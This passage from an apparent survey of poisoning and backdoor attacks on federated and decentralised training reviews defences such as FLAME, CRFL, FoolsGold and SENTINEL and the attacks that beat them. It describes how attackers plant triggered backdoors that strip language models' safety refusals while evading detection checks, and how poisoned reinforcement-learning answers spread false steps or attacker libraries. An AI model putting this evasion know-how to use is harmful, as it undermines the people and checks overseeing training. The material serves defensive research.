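The method assumes an honest majority in each round, and it seems likely to discard honest nodes with unusual data. Nguyen and colleagues report a "negligible impact" on accuracy in tests on images, word prediction and network intrusion detection. They also derive how much noise is enough to remove a backdoor, but the proof covers only linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight and add up the results. The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

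*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later defeated FLAME with two dishonest nodes out of 20. The attack trained these nodes to send updates that were at a similar angle to the honest ones, had the maximum length that clipping allowed, and carried a backdoor strong enough to survive the noise. The backdoor worked 56 per cent of the time with two dishonest nodes and 98 per cent with eight. This is a harsh test, because the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own.

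### A guarantee against small backdoors

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), short for "certifiably robust federated learning", comes with a proof of robustness. In each round, the server clips the whole model instead of the separate updates. If the length of the list of weights, measured as before, exceeds a limit, the server shrinks all the weights in proportion, and then it adds noise. After the last round, it makes many copies of the finished model, each with different noise, and the copies vote on every input.

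The proof compares two training runs that are identical except that one contains a backdoor. Clipping and repeated noise keep the two finished models statistically close, and noisy copies of two similar models usually vote the same way. If the winning class has a large enough lead, the server can calculate a radius for that input, which is the most an attacker could have altered the training examples and their labels without changing the answer. If the lead is too small, the system gives no answer.

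These copies all come from one model, unlike the voters in Deep Partition Aggregation, so a strong backdoor will be present in every copy. But CRFL takes less computation to train. Xie and colleagues contrast it with a method that guarantees protection against dishonest nodes but requires training hundreds of federated models.

The guarantee also applies only when the server is honest and all the dishonest nodes attack once each, in the same round, and train honestly afterwards. It does not cover an attacker who stays under the limit and returns every ten rounds.

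*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) presents F3BA, an attack that defeated the CRFL defence at moderate noise levels. Raising the noise until the certified radius covered the trigger did stop the attack, but with "a huge sacrifice on accuracy".

### Removing what the filters miss

Fenaux and colleagues suggest why these defences keep failing. Filters and clipping work well against updates that differ greatly from the honest ones, while further training on clean data works well against weak backdoors, whose updates differ only slightly. If the server uses only one of these methods, an attacker who knows which one can choose an update it handles badly. Using both should leave the attacker far fewer such updates, or none.

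They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 nodes. For the clean-up, the server trained the model further on 2,000 clean images, 4 per cent of the total. They counted a defence as broken if the backdoor worked at least half the time. For each defence, the table gives the smallest number of dishonest nodes that broke it and the results with that number. Two defences held, so their results are with eight dishonest nodes, the most they tried.

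| Defence | Dishonest nodes needed | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% |
| Clean-up alone | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% |
| Clipping and clean-up | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Krum and clean-up | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME and clean-up | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |

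The best combination is a large improvement on FLAME alone, but its accuracy is about eight points lower than with no defence. It also worked when the nodes had different mixtures of images. However, a backdoor that works 27 per cent of the time counts as defeated here, and it could still be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The tests cover only small image classifiers, and nobody has proved that the gap is closed. Like FLTrust, the method also needs the server to have trustworthy clean data.

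### A hidden trigger in a language model

Companies and research groups increasingly train language models at several sites that exchange updates over long distances. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) took three widely used language models that had already been trained to refuse harmful requests and tested whether one dishonest site could undo that safety training.

The basic attack trained the site's copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. Two checks on the server were effective against it. One sent harmful requests to each submitted model and looked for harmful answers. The other rejected updates that made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

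Tang and colleagues then designed a version of the attack to evade both checks. The model kept refusing harmful requests unless a secret trigger was present, and a training penalty limited changes that would harm its ordinary performance. With one dishonest participant, the attack worked 80 per cent of the time without making the model worse at ordinary tasks, and the checks detected it only 7 per cent of the time.

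Other accounts of the work give somewhat different figures. An earlier workshop version by Tang and colleagues, on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, reports more than 70 per cent success and less than 5 per cent detection with "a few attackers". A blog summary of the final paper names LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models and gives success rates of 74 to 93 per cent, again with less than 5 per cent detection. In all three versions, the attack usually succeeds and is rarely detected.

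The checks fail for the same reason as the green-car test. They run the model without the trigger, and the attacker has trained it to behave well in that case. Sending more harmful requests of the same kind would hardly help unless one happened to contain the trigger. Clipping or filtering the updates doesn't require knowing the trigger, but most of the evidence for those defences comes from much smaller models.

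### When merging dilutes a backdoor

Averaging gives some protection because it shrinks every node's contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a backdoor that labels any image with a special pattern of pixels as a bird. When the dishonest nodes only poisoned their data, the merged model labelled such images as birds 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Model replacement planted the same backdoor successfully. A lone attacker's backdoor may also fade over later rounds, according to *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*.

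In principle, merging models that have trained separately should dilute a backdoor in the same way. If ten developers each fine-tune a copy of the same model and average the results, any change that only one of them made shrinks to a tenth of its size. A backdoor that needs the full change may stop working. This is most likely when the backdoor's creator didn't expect the models to be merged, for example because the poison came from a web page.

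An attacker who does expect it can make the changes ten times as large, as in model replacement, unless someone checks their size. Merging once at the end also leaves no later rounds of training by honest participants to gradually remove the backdoor. The FlexOlmo tests also showed that models trained separately and merged only at the end can lose most of what they learned on their own.

Like voting, averaging does not protect against a backdoor in the weights that all the models started from. It also doesn't help if a model is split by layers and only one node holds a given stage, because there is no clean copy of that stage to average with. Researchers have planted a backdoor by controlling a single intermediate stage.

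## Fake identities, colluding nodes and hidden dependence

Krum, the trimmed mean, FLAME and the voting schemes protect a model only while the attacker holds less than a certain share of the nodes. None of them checks this condition. They count nodes, and a node may be just an account on a network. One person can run hundreds of accounts, several owners can secretly cooperate, and honest owners can all depend on the same software.

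### The attacker's share in a single round

Suppose 20 per cent of all nodes are malicious and the server draws ten at random for each round. On average, two of the ten will be malicious, but sometimes six or more will be, which is a majority. If C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of ten,

chance of a malicious majority = sum of C(10, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10

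The attacker would have a majority in about 0.6 per cent of rounds, or about 19 rounds in a run of 3,000, like the Japanese Gboard run. In each of those rounds, the attacker could make a median return almost any value. Krum's guarantee fails more often, because with ten nodes it covers at most three Byzantine ones.

| Malicious share of all nodes | Four or more of ten drawn | Majority of ten drawn | Majority of 100 drawn |
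|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 0.6% | Less than one in a billion |
| 30% | 35% | 5% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 62% | 17% | 1.7% |

Sampling more nodes in each round makes it much less likely that an attacker holds a majority of the sample, but only while the attacker controls less than half of all nodes. An attacker who can create nodes freely can reach any share of them.

### One person posing as many

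Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this problem its name. Peer-to-peer systems often protect themselves by giving the same task to several machines, which achieves nothing if all of them belong to one attacker. Douceur argued that in a large network, only a central authority can reliably establish that two accounts belong to different parties. Without one, participants can only test newcomers or rely on others to vouch for them, and Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

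- A test of resources limits attackers only in proportion to their resources. If the weakest permitted machine has one graphics card, someone with 500 cards can pass as 500 nodes.
- Everyone must take the test at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can pass it under one name, then reuse the same hardware under the next.
- If a newcomer needs a certain number of vouchers, that many dishonest nodes can admit any number of fakes.
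- Even one weak machine can gain extra identities if honest nodes do their testing at different times. With 1,000 honest nodes and 50 vouchers per newcomer, it can gain 20.

These limits apply even in a network that never loses a message. They also reduce the protection a robust rule offers. If a rule tolerates 25 per cent malicious nodes and each attacker runs ten nodes, the rule tolerates only about 2.5 per cent malicious participants.

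### Making identities scarce

An organiser can make fake nodes harder to create, but each method also keeps out some honest people or reduces their influence.

| Method | What an attacker needs for each extra node | Cost in openness |
|---|---|---|
| Approved membership | A false identity that convinces the approver | Nobody can join without permission |
| Proof of hardware | Another machine, bought or rented | People with weak machines cannot join |
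| Deposit | More money to lock up | People without spare money cannot join |
| Reputation | A period of honest work | Newcomers have little influence at first |

Suppose a run has 100 honest nodes and requires a deposit of $1,000 per node. An attacker would need 25 fake nodes for a 20 per cent share, which takes $25,000 in deposits, or 101 for a majority, which takes $101,000. The attacker may also get the money back unless the organiser can prove misconduct and confiscate it. Confiscation would also help to deter false work. Deposits and hardware tests therefore stop a poor attacker but may not stop a rich one. Requiring nodes to build a reputation slows an attack, but a patient attacker can behave well until the fakes have enough influence.

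Requiring approval to join suits a group of hospitals that already know each other, but the approver becomes a single point of failure because it can admit fake identities of its own. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers by the defence they proposed, and about half either recommended some form of trusted certification or offered no solution.

Some systems depend on a central authority without appearing to. For example, a network that identifies machines by keys built into their chips depends on the chip maker. Douceur warned that organisers should know about such dependence, because the authority may change its practices for reasons unrelated to the system. Secure hardware also can't verify that a node's data are sound, so a machine running the right program can still train on poisoned examples.

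### Nodes that are too alike

A server that can't keep fake nodes out may still be able to recognise them. Fake nodes with a common aim push the model in similar directions round after round, while honest nodes with different data push it in various directions. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence that uses this difference and doesn't need an estimate of how many nodes are malicious.

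An attack can succeed with very few fake nodes. In one experiment, ten honest nodes each held images of a different handwritten digit. Adding one fake node, with 1s labelled as 7s, made the model misclassify 36 per cent of 1s as 7s. With two fakes, the figure rose to 96 per cent. The fakes were two of the 12 nodes, but they outnumbered the one honest node that had any 1s.

FoolsGold works as follows:

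1. The server adds up all the updates that each node has sent so far.
2. It measures the cosine of the angle between every pair of totals, concentrating on the weights that most affect the model's answers.
3. It finds each node's highest similarity to any other node, making an allowance for nodes that merely resemble a more suspicious one.
4. It subtracts this similarity from 1 and rescales the results so that the highest is 1. If the result for a node is α, its update is multiplied by ln(α ÷ (1 − α)) + 0.5, with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1.

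Suppose two fakes have a similarity of 0.95 and every honest node has a highest similarity of 0.2. Subtracting from 1 gives 0.05 for the fakes and 0.8 for the honest nodes, which rescale to 0.0625 and 1. The last step gives the fakes no influence and the honest nodes full influence.

In one test, FoolsGold stopped 990 fake nodes from overpowering ten honest ones. A large group of fakes is easier to detect because each has more others to resemble. A lone attacker resembles no other node and can get through, so Fung and colleagues suggest using MultiKrum as well. FoolsGold also has to see every node's updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Comparing every pair becomes slow in large networks, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), which adapts the idea to peer-to-peer training, adds that storing the models takes a lot of memory.

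Colluding nodes can also vary their updates to avoid looking alike. Suppose an attacker with two fake nodes wants to raise one weight by 1, and a second weight hardly affects the model. One node sends (1, 5) and the other sends (1, −5). The cosine similarity is −0.92, so the updates look opposed, but their average is (1, 0), the change the attacker wanted. In tests on digits, this trick worked when FoolsGold compared all the weights and failed when it compared only the most important ones, fewer than a tenth of the total. Comparing only the top hundredth made honest nodes look like colluders.

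A more careful attacker can track how similar the fakes have become and send poison only when the similarity is low. In one example, Fung and colleagues estimated that this would take at least ten fakes for every honest node with relevant data, compared with slightly more than one without FoolsGold. That helps the defence if identities are expensive, but makes little difference if they are free.

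### A trigger in pieces

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) found another way to make colluding nodes look different. In their distributed backdoor attack, four nodes each train on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four small rectangles in an image. No node trains on the whole pattern, but the merged model responds more strongly to the whole than to any single piece. In a test on handwritten digits, the backdoor still worked 89 per cent of the time after 50 rounds, compared with 21 per cent for one attacker using the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues also reported that the attack evaded FoolsGold and an approximate geometric median. *DBA-DFL* (2025) adapts the attack to peer-to-peer training by giving each cluster of nodes a full set of pieces.

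However, the comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers, since the split trigger had four attackers instead of one. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with the same attackers all using the whole trigger. They made that comparison in a set of 875 training runs.

Adding attackers raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setup. When the number of attackers stayed the same and the split and whole triggers were equally well tuned, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one setting, a single attacker who attacked four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. Robust aggregation rules also filtered out split-trigger and whole-trigger updates about equally well, so splitting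 did little to hide the attack.

Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were in the four corners of the image rather than close together. After Neural Cleanse, a method that reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, the corner version's success rate was 23 points higher than the whole trigger's. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86 per cent as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19 per cent in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the complete pattern could therefore miss several smaller backdoors.

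Lian and colleagues tested only patches on images, so text triggers may behave differently. For images, the number of poisoned updates an attacker can get into training seems to matter more than how the attacker divides the trigger.

### Partners with different aims

Attackers with different goals can also help each other, for example by selling information or sharing costs. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied such partnerships across a model's whole life, not just in federated training. In one, an attacker poisons the training data so that the model memorises more of it, and a partner later queries the finished model to find out whose records it contains.

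They tested five combinations of attacks that earlier work had not explored, and four helped the second attacker. In one, the first attacker reconstructs training photographs from gradients, which a participant in a federated run may be able to see. The second attacker then uses the photographs to estimate the proportions of men and women in the training data. For photographs of celebrities, the second attacker's accuracy in telling a balanced dataset from a very unbalanced one rose from 63 to 88 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The same kind of help made much less difference when the second attacker wanted to know whether a particular image was in the data.

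The fifth combination was poisoning a model and then stealing a copy of it. Poisoning made both the copies and the original worse.

Duddu and colleagues offer a guideline for predicting which attacks will combine well, but it relies on correlations and has no theoretical guarantee. Their photograph example still shows a gap in the robust rules, because the node that reconstructs the photographs can send honest updates throughout, and a count of Byzantine nodes based on their updates would miss it.

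### What share is realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that researchers had greatly exaggerated the threat to large phone networks. Studies of attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25 per cent of the nodes. For Gboard, which has about a billion installations, 25 per cent would be 250 million phones.

They estimated that a realistic attacker could control at most about 0.1 per cent of phones by tampering with their data, or 0.01 per cent by breaking into them and altering their updates. Buying a phone to break into costs about $25, so even 0.01 per cent of Gboard's phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to evade security software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that many hacked phones could probably make more money by stealing passwords. These estimates are based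 on surveys and discussions with specialists, not measurements of real attacks. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such a network.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 to 34,000 nodes, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. They used images, handwriting and shopping records, and designed attacks stronger than earlier ones. With plain averaging, poisoning the data held by 0.1 per cent of nodes lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent.

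The damage from altered updates is less clear. With 0.01 per cent of nodes dishonest, or about three of the 34,000 in the handwriting test, the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 in its results section. Norm clipping kept the loss below 1 point in most tests, even with 1 per cent of nodes dishonest. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that simple defences are enough for real phone networks.

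Random selection provides much of the protection. If 0.01 per cent of nodes are dishonest and the server draws 50 at random for each round, about 99.5 per cent of rounds contain no attacker.

Shejwalkar and colleagues study only attacks on overall accuracy, and a backdoor may need very few nodes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that eight dishonest nodes among 80,000 (0.01 per cent) were enough to make a backdoor in a word predictor work half the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has already dealt with Sybil attacks, so their results show how useful a tight limit on fake identities is, but not how to achieve one.

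The estimate does not apply to small runs. One dishonest participant among 20 is 5 per cent of the total, which is 500 times the limit for altered updates, and one among 100 is still 100 times the limit. Small runs also have no attacker-free rounds if everyone takes part in every round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker is unlikely to control a participant for long in runs with 2 to 100 organisations, such as banks and hospitals. These organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk prosecution if they cheat. The study therefore tested only poisoned data from the organisations' customers and patients, and this data had no effect even on plain averaging. The argument is reasonable for established institutions but much weaker for a run with 100 anonymous volunteers.

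### Failing together without a conspiracy

Even if every node has a different honest owner, many nodes may fail together. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that an attacker could build a network of hacked phones by compromising a popular app or a software kit that many apps use. The phones' owners would not have to cooperate or know about the attack.

Suppose 100 organisations train a model together and 45 of them rent machines from the same cloud provider. If one break-in at the provider gives an attacker access to all 45, the attacker needs only six more for a majority, which makes seven break-ins instead of 51. A count of nodes can also hide common ownership, as in the *Agora* run, where Pluralis itself at one point supplied most of the computing power.

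Shared data and shared starting weights are harder to notice, because the nodes may do everything correctly. One poisoned web page can influence every honest update, just as it can affect every model in a group that votes. Duddu and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers choose a model's starting weights so that normal training on clean data produces the behaviour they want, such as a backdoor. A robust rule would not help, because all the updates it receives would be honest. Nor would FoolsGold, which detects similar updates, because these nodes' updates may be quite different.

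An organiser can reduce the risk by recording each node's owner, cloud provider, software and data sources, and limiting the total influence of any group that shares one of them. With a limit of 10 per cent per cloud provider, the 45 organisations in the example would have the influence of about six independent ones. However, participants would have to reveal more about themselves, and the model would learn less from the nodes in large groups. Using two separately written versions of the training software would also make it less likely that one bug or break-in affects everyone.

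Shared starting weights are the hardest dependence to remove, because averaging models' weights works badly when the models start from different ones. Participants can use independent starting weights only if they train separate models and combine the outputs by voting.

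## Attacks when nodes exchange activations or generated answers

Robust averaging works by comparing updates to the same weights. There is much less to compare in pipeline parallelism, where nodes pass each other the intermediate results of a calculation, or in shared reinforcement learning, where they exchange text the model has written and all learn from it.

### How an error spreads through a pipeline

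The first node in a pipeline turns a batch of text into lists of numbers called activations. Each later node runs the activations it receives through its own layers and passes the results to the next, until the last node compares the model's predictions with the real text. The nodes then pass back gradients, which measure how the error would change if each node's activations changed. Each node uses these gradients to adjust its weights and compute the gradients for the node before it.

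Suppose three nodes each multiply what they receive by their own weight of 2, so an input of 1 becomes 2, then 4, then 8. If 8 is the right answer, no weight needs to change. But if the second node sends −4 instead of 4, the third node outputs −8. With an input of −4, a lower weight would bring its output closer to 8, so the third node lowers a weight that was already correct. The returned gradients then cause the first node to raise its weight, which was also correct. The first and third nodes are both honest and calculate correctly.

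When several nodes hold the same stage, they average their gradients for the weights they share. A rule such as Krum can protect that average, but not the signals that pass between stages. If 128 nodes form eight pipelines of 16 stages, one malicious node in each pipeline can corrupt the work of every pipeline, although only 6 per cent of the nodes are malicious.

Taking the median of the activations would not help either, because the eight nodes in a stage work on different pieces of text. Their activations should differ, and the median would not match any of the texts.

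### The first attacks, and a check that repeats the work

In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), Lu, Yuan and colleagues described these problems and tested two simple attacks. They fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion weights, split across six machines. In the forward attack, a malicious stage reversed the sign of every activation it sent on. In the backward attack, it sent random noise instead of gradients.

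Lu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When the attacks hit 70 per cent of training steps, a 1.5-billion-weight model's perplexity on web text rose from 53 to 3,226 with reversed activations and to 2,065 with noise. The results at 30 per cent were erratic, and some attacked models did better than models trained normally. The researchers suspect the models were memorising their training data, because the tests left out dropout, a standard technique for preventing this.

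Their defence has each node check the one before it:

1. Each node keeps a copy of the previous node's layers as well as its own.
2. It receives the previous node's input along with its output, repeats the calculation and raises an alarm if the results differ.
3. Each node also sends its output directly to the node two stages further on, so that the node in between cannot lie about what it received.
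4. After an alarm, a central server sends the batch around the two suspect stages, and training continues.

With forward attacks on half of the steps, the same model's perplexity on web text was 2,435 without the defence and 37 with it. The defence clearly prevented the collapse, but the comparison overstates its benefit, because 37 is better than the 53 reached with no attack. In the published version, *Position* (2024), Lu and colleagues describe the method as a "100% detection strategy". It assumes that the first stage, the last stage and the central server are honest, and it requires every stage's work to be done twice.

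### Comparing signals with a running average

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, tried to avoid that cost. They work at Pluralis, and estimate that duplicating the work would halve the speed of training. Their system looks for signals that are statistically unusual:

1. Trusted computers called verifiers sit between the stages, and all activations and gradients pass through them.
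2. The run starts with honest nodes only, while the verifiers learn what normal signals look like. In most of the tests, this took the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps.
3. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations from its stage and another of the gradients.
4. It measures how far each new signal is from the running average, in four different ways.
5. If any of the four distances is abnormal, it flags the signal and leaves it out of the running average.
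6. It warns the other verifiers that the batch is tainted, so that they don't blame honest nodes for passing the error on.
7. On the way back, it replaces the tainted gradients with the running average, and the nodes carry on without noticing.

The running average works like momentum. With β at 0.9 for activations, the latest step contributes a tenth of the new average and earlier steps contribute the rest. When Dolatabadi and colleagues left out the earlier steps and compared signals only with the current step's average, 77 per cent of the nodes they banned were honest.

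The four distances detect different kinds of tampering. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between each number in the signal and its counterpart in the running average. The normalised Euclidean distance rescales both lists to the same mean and spread, so it measures differences in pattern rather than size. The sign flip ratio is the share of numbers that have the opposite sign in the running average. The sliced Wasserstein distance compares how the values are distributed along randomly chosen directions.

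Suppose the running average is (3, −1, 2, −4). If a node sends (30, −10, 20, −40), its sign flip ratio and normalised distance are both 0, but the mean absolute difference is 22.5. If it sends (−3, 1, −2, 4), the mean absolute difference is only 5, but every sign is wrong. In a test with a mixture of attacks, using all four measures together banned fewer honest nodes and missed fewer malicious ones than using the best single measure.

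The verifier also has to decide how large a distance is abnormal, and this changes during training. It takes the distances from the last 100 steps and finds their median and quartiles, the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list. It flags a new signal if

|distance − median| ≥ k × (upper quartile − lower quartile)

Suppose the quartiles are 0.8 and 1.2 and the median is 1.0. With k at the conventional 1.5, the verifier flags any distance of 0.4 or less, or of 1.6 or more. The lower limit catches a node that skips the computation and sends back the running average, since its distance is 0 and real text never produces perfectly average activations. The verifier adjusts k to keep false alarms below a target such as 1 per cent.

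The verifier counts the violations it flags for each node and bans the node at five, or immediately if a deviation is 100 times above the threshold. The count falls by one after 100 clean steps in a row. If more than half of the nodes in a stage look abnormal at once, the verifier attributes this to a change in training itself and clears the flags.

### How well the checks work

Dolatabadi and colleagues tried more than 75 attack setups. Most used a model with 600 million weights on 128 nodes, arranged as 16 stages with eight nodes each. In the tests below, two of the eight nodes in a stage were malicious. Loss measures the error in the model's predictions, and F1 combines precision, the share of banned nodes that were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious nodes that the system banned:

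F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Attack | Loss without checks | Loss with checks | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations replaced with noise of a plausible size | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Random noise added to activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 88% |
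| 1% of gradient signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A loss of 11.76 is what random guessing among 128,000 tokens would give, so the first attack destroyed the model. Across all the setups, the checks usually caught the most damaging attacks, and F1 was mostly above 90 per cent. The attacks that escaped were generally weak, but the last one in the table was never detected and raised the model's perplexity by about 19 per cent.

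The results are weaker when attackers use different methods at the same time. With three malicious nodes in every eight and a random mixture of attacks, F1 was between 87 and 90 per cent, and between 8 and 18 per cent of the banned nodes were honest. The final loss stayed within about 0.01 of normal. Wrongful bans are a problem for an open run because the volunteers affected may not come back.

The checks also performed worse with larger models. In a run with 4 billion weights and 176 nodes, F1 was about 80 per cent. The checks missed almost a third of the malicious nodes, and the final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. With 1.2 billion weights and 64 nodes, the checks missed every node that added random noise to its activations. They detected every node that sent old activations, but five out of eight bans were applied to honest nodes. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not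 retuned the settings for this model, which may explain some of the errors.

They also tested attackers who knew how the checks worked. These attackers kept their own running averages and sent signals that drifted from those averages towards a chosen target. The system caught them all, because an honest majority kept the true running average from following the drift. Collusion was harder to handle, and false alarms rose considerably when more than about 60 per cent of the malicious nodes coordinated their attacks.

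### What the checks take for granted

SENTINEL needs verifiers that everyone can trust. Dolatabadi and colleagues propose adding the checks to SWARM's trainers, the programs that already carry signals between stages, and having the organiser run those trainers. Each trainer costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a node with a suitable GPU. The checks succeeded against attacks in a test on SWARM with 128 nodes and 32 trainers, and the same attacks disrupted the run when the checks were off. But the organiser then sees every signal and decides whom to ban, so control is more centralised than computation. The verifiers would also have to run somewhere else in Pluralis's later design, which has no central trainers.

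The organiser must provide honest nodes for the warm-up too. For a model with 40 stages, Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest starting with 40 trusted nodes and then admitting 280 volunteers, so that the organiser provides an eighth of the nodes. They also assume that the nodes running the first and last stages are honest throughout, because these stages handle the text and calculate the loss.

Each stage must also have more honest nodes than malicious ones. The tests ensured this by placing a fixed number of attackers in every stage, but random assignment would not guarantee it. If each node in the 14 middle stages has a 25 per cent chance of being malicious, at least one stage will have four or more malicious nodes out of eight about 82 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, this happens about 7 per cent of the time. Larger stages are much safer. By a formula in the paper, 16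 stages of 100 nodes would all have honest majorities with 99 per cent confidence if at most 492 of the 1,600 nodes, or 31 per cent, were malicious.

SENTINEL does not check the averaging of gradients within a stage, so a node could pass on correct activations but send false gradients. Combining SENTINEL with Krum or Bulyan should protect against attacks on both activations and gradients. In a test with mixed attacks, the two combinations reached F1 scores of 87 and 83 per cent, and the final loss was only slightly higher than with SENTINEL alone.

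### A backdoor from a single stage

The attacks described so far visibly degrade the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that a node in the middle of a pipeline can also plant a backdoor, even though it controls only its own layers and never sees the model's input or output text.

Researchers took a language model with 1 billion weights, already trained to refuse harmful requests, split it into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. Before the run, the attacker, who held the second stage, used a separate copy of the public model to work out a change to that stage's layers that would make the model comply with harmful requests containing a secret trigger. The attacker then blended this change in gradually while the other nodes trained normally.

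With the trigger present, the finished model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests, compared with about 20 per cent after the same fine-tuning without an attack. Its performance on the finance data hardly changed. Further safety training reduced the backdoor's success rate only to a little over 60 per cent. When the attacker instead added the whole change at the start, the model's error rose sharply and visibly, and the later safety training removed the backdoor.

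The attacker has to know the starting weights and which layers it will hold. Neither requirement is hard to meet, since an open run has to give its participants the weights, and an attacker could prepare a change for every possible stage. However, Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, and each stage had a single node, so the attacker held the only copy of its layers. If several nodes held the stage, the attacker's change would be averaged with the other nodes' updates, and a robust averaging rule might limit it.

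Nobody seems to have tested SENTINEL or a similar check against this attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats SENTINEL does not address, and Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. In *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from their employer, Gensyn, Ersoy and Blagoev warn that checks based on how well the model is learning may provide no security.

SENTINEL would probably struggle against this attack. The attacker creates the backdoor before the run, so the trigger need not appear in the shared training data, and the verifiers would receive only activations from ordinary text. With one node per stage, the running average would also contain only the attacker's signals and would follow any slow change. Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that undetected tampering can move training only a limited distance from a good solution, but their proof concerns the average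 error, which a backdoor barely affects.

Having another node independently update a copy of the stage, as in the defence by Lu and colleagues, might reveal the attack because the outputs of the two versions would gradually diverge. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses a different arrangement, in which neighbours exchange small sets of add-on weights. It proposes that nodes test the weights they receive and share the results.

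### Learning from other nodes' answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers often use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, to improve language models at mathematics and programming:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An automatic check scores each one, usually 1 if the format and the final result are right and 0 otherwise.
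3. The trainer compares each score with the others in the group.
4. If an answer did better than average, training makes every token in it more likely. If it did worse, training makes every token less likely.

The comparison in step 3 gives each answer a number called its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose three of 12 answers are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

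This method is easy to divide among many nodes because they can generate answers separately and exchange only text, which is far smaller than a set of gradients. The 14 Macs in the Pluralis experiment worked in a similar way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a larger run in which validators check the answers that untrusted nodes send.

Some training methods learn from people's stated preferences between answers, which an attacker can falsify. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that GRPO with automatic scoring is essentially immune to this attack because it uses no such preferences. But if strangers write the answers, they can poison the answers themselves.

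### Poisoned answers with full marks

The weakness is in step 4. A single number raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer, but the check covers only the format and the final result. An answer can therefore contain any text in its working and still get the maximum score, and the other nodes will learn to write the same text.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested two kinds of poisoned answer. Out-of-context answers contain something unrelated to the task, such as an irrelevant phrase at the start, or are needlessly long. In-context answers have the solution itself altered. For example, an intermediate step may state that 2 + 2 = 5, or a program may load a library that the attacker controls and could later make harmful.

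The tests used four nodes, one of them malicious, each training a model with 1.5 billion weights. The honest nodes began to reproduce the irrelevant phrase almost immediately, and after about 40 rounds nearly all their answers contained it. The false equation appeared in about 90 per cent of relevant answers, and the attacker's library in just over half. The remaining attack more than doubled the length of the honest nodes' answers, which would make the model more expensive to run.

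A few poisoned answers have such a large effect because GRPO rewards answers for being better than their group. Early in training, honest answers are mostly wrong. If all the honest answers in a group score 0 and a share x of the group is poisoned and scores 1, the total push towards the poisoned text is proportional to

x × advantage = √(x × (1 − x))

This is 0.5 when half of the answers are poisoned and still 0.4 when only a fifth are. It falls to 0 when all are poisoned, because no answer can be better than its group if every answer gets the same score. As the honest answers improve, the poisoned ones stand out less, so the attacker needs more of them. Blagoev and colleagues saw this in models twice as large, where most of the attacks still worked but took longer.

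The attack's success also depends on whether all the nodes answer the same questions. When they do, poisoned answers compete with honest ones, and the attack fails if the malicious share is very small. When each node chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers, the attacker decides what the poisoned answers compete with. In that case, cutting the malicious share hardly weakened the attack.

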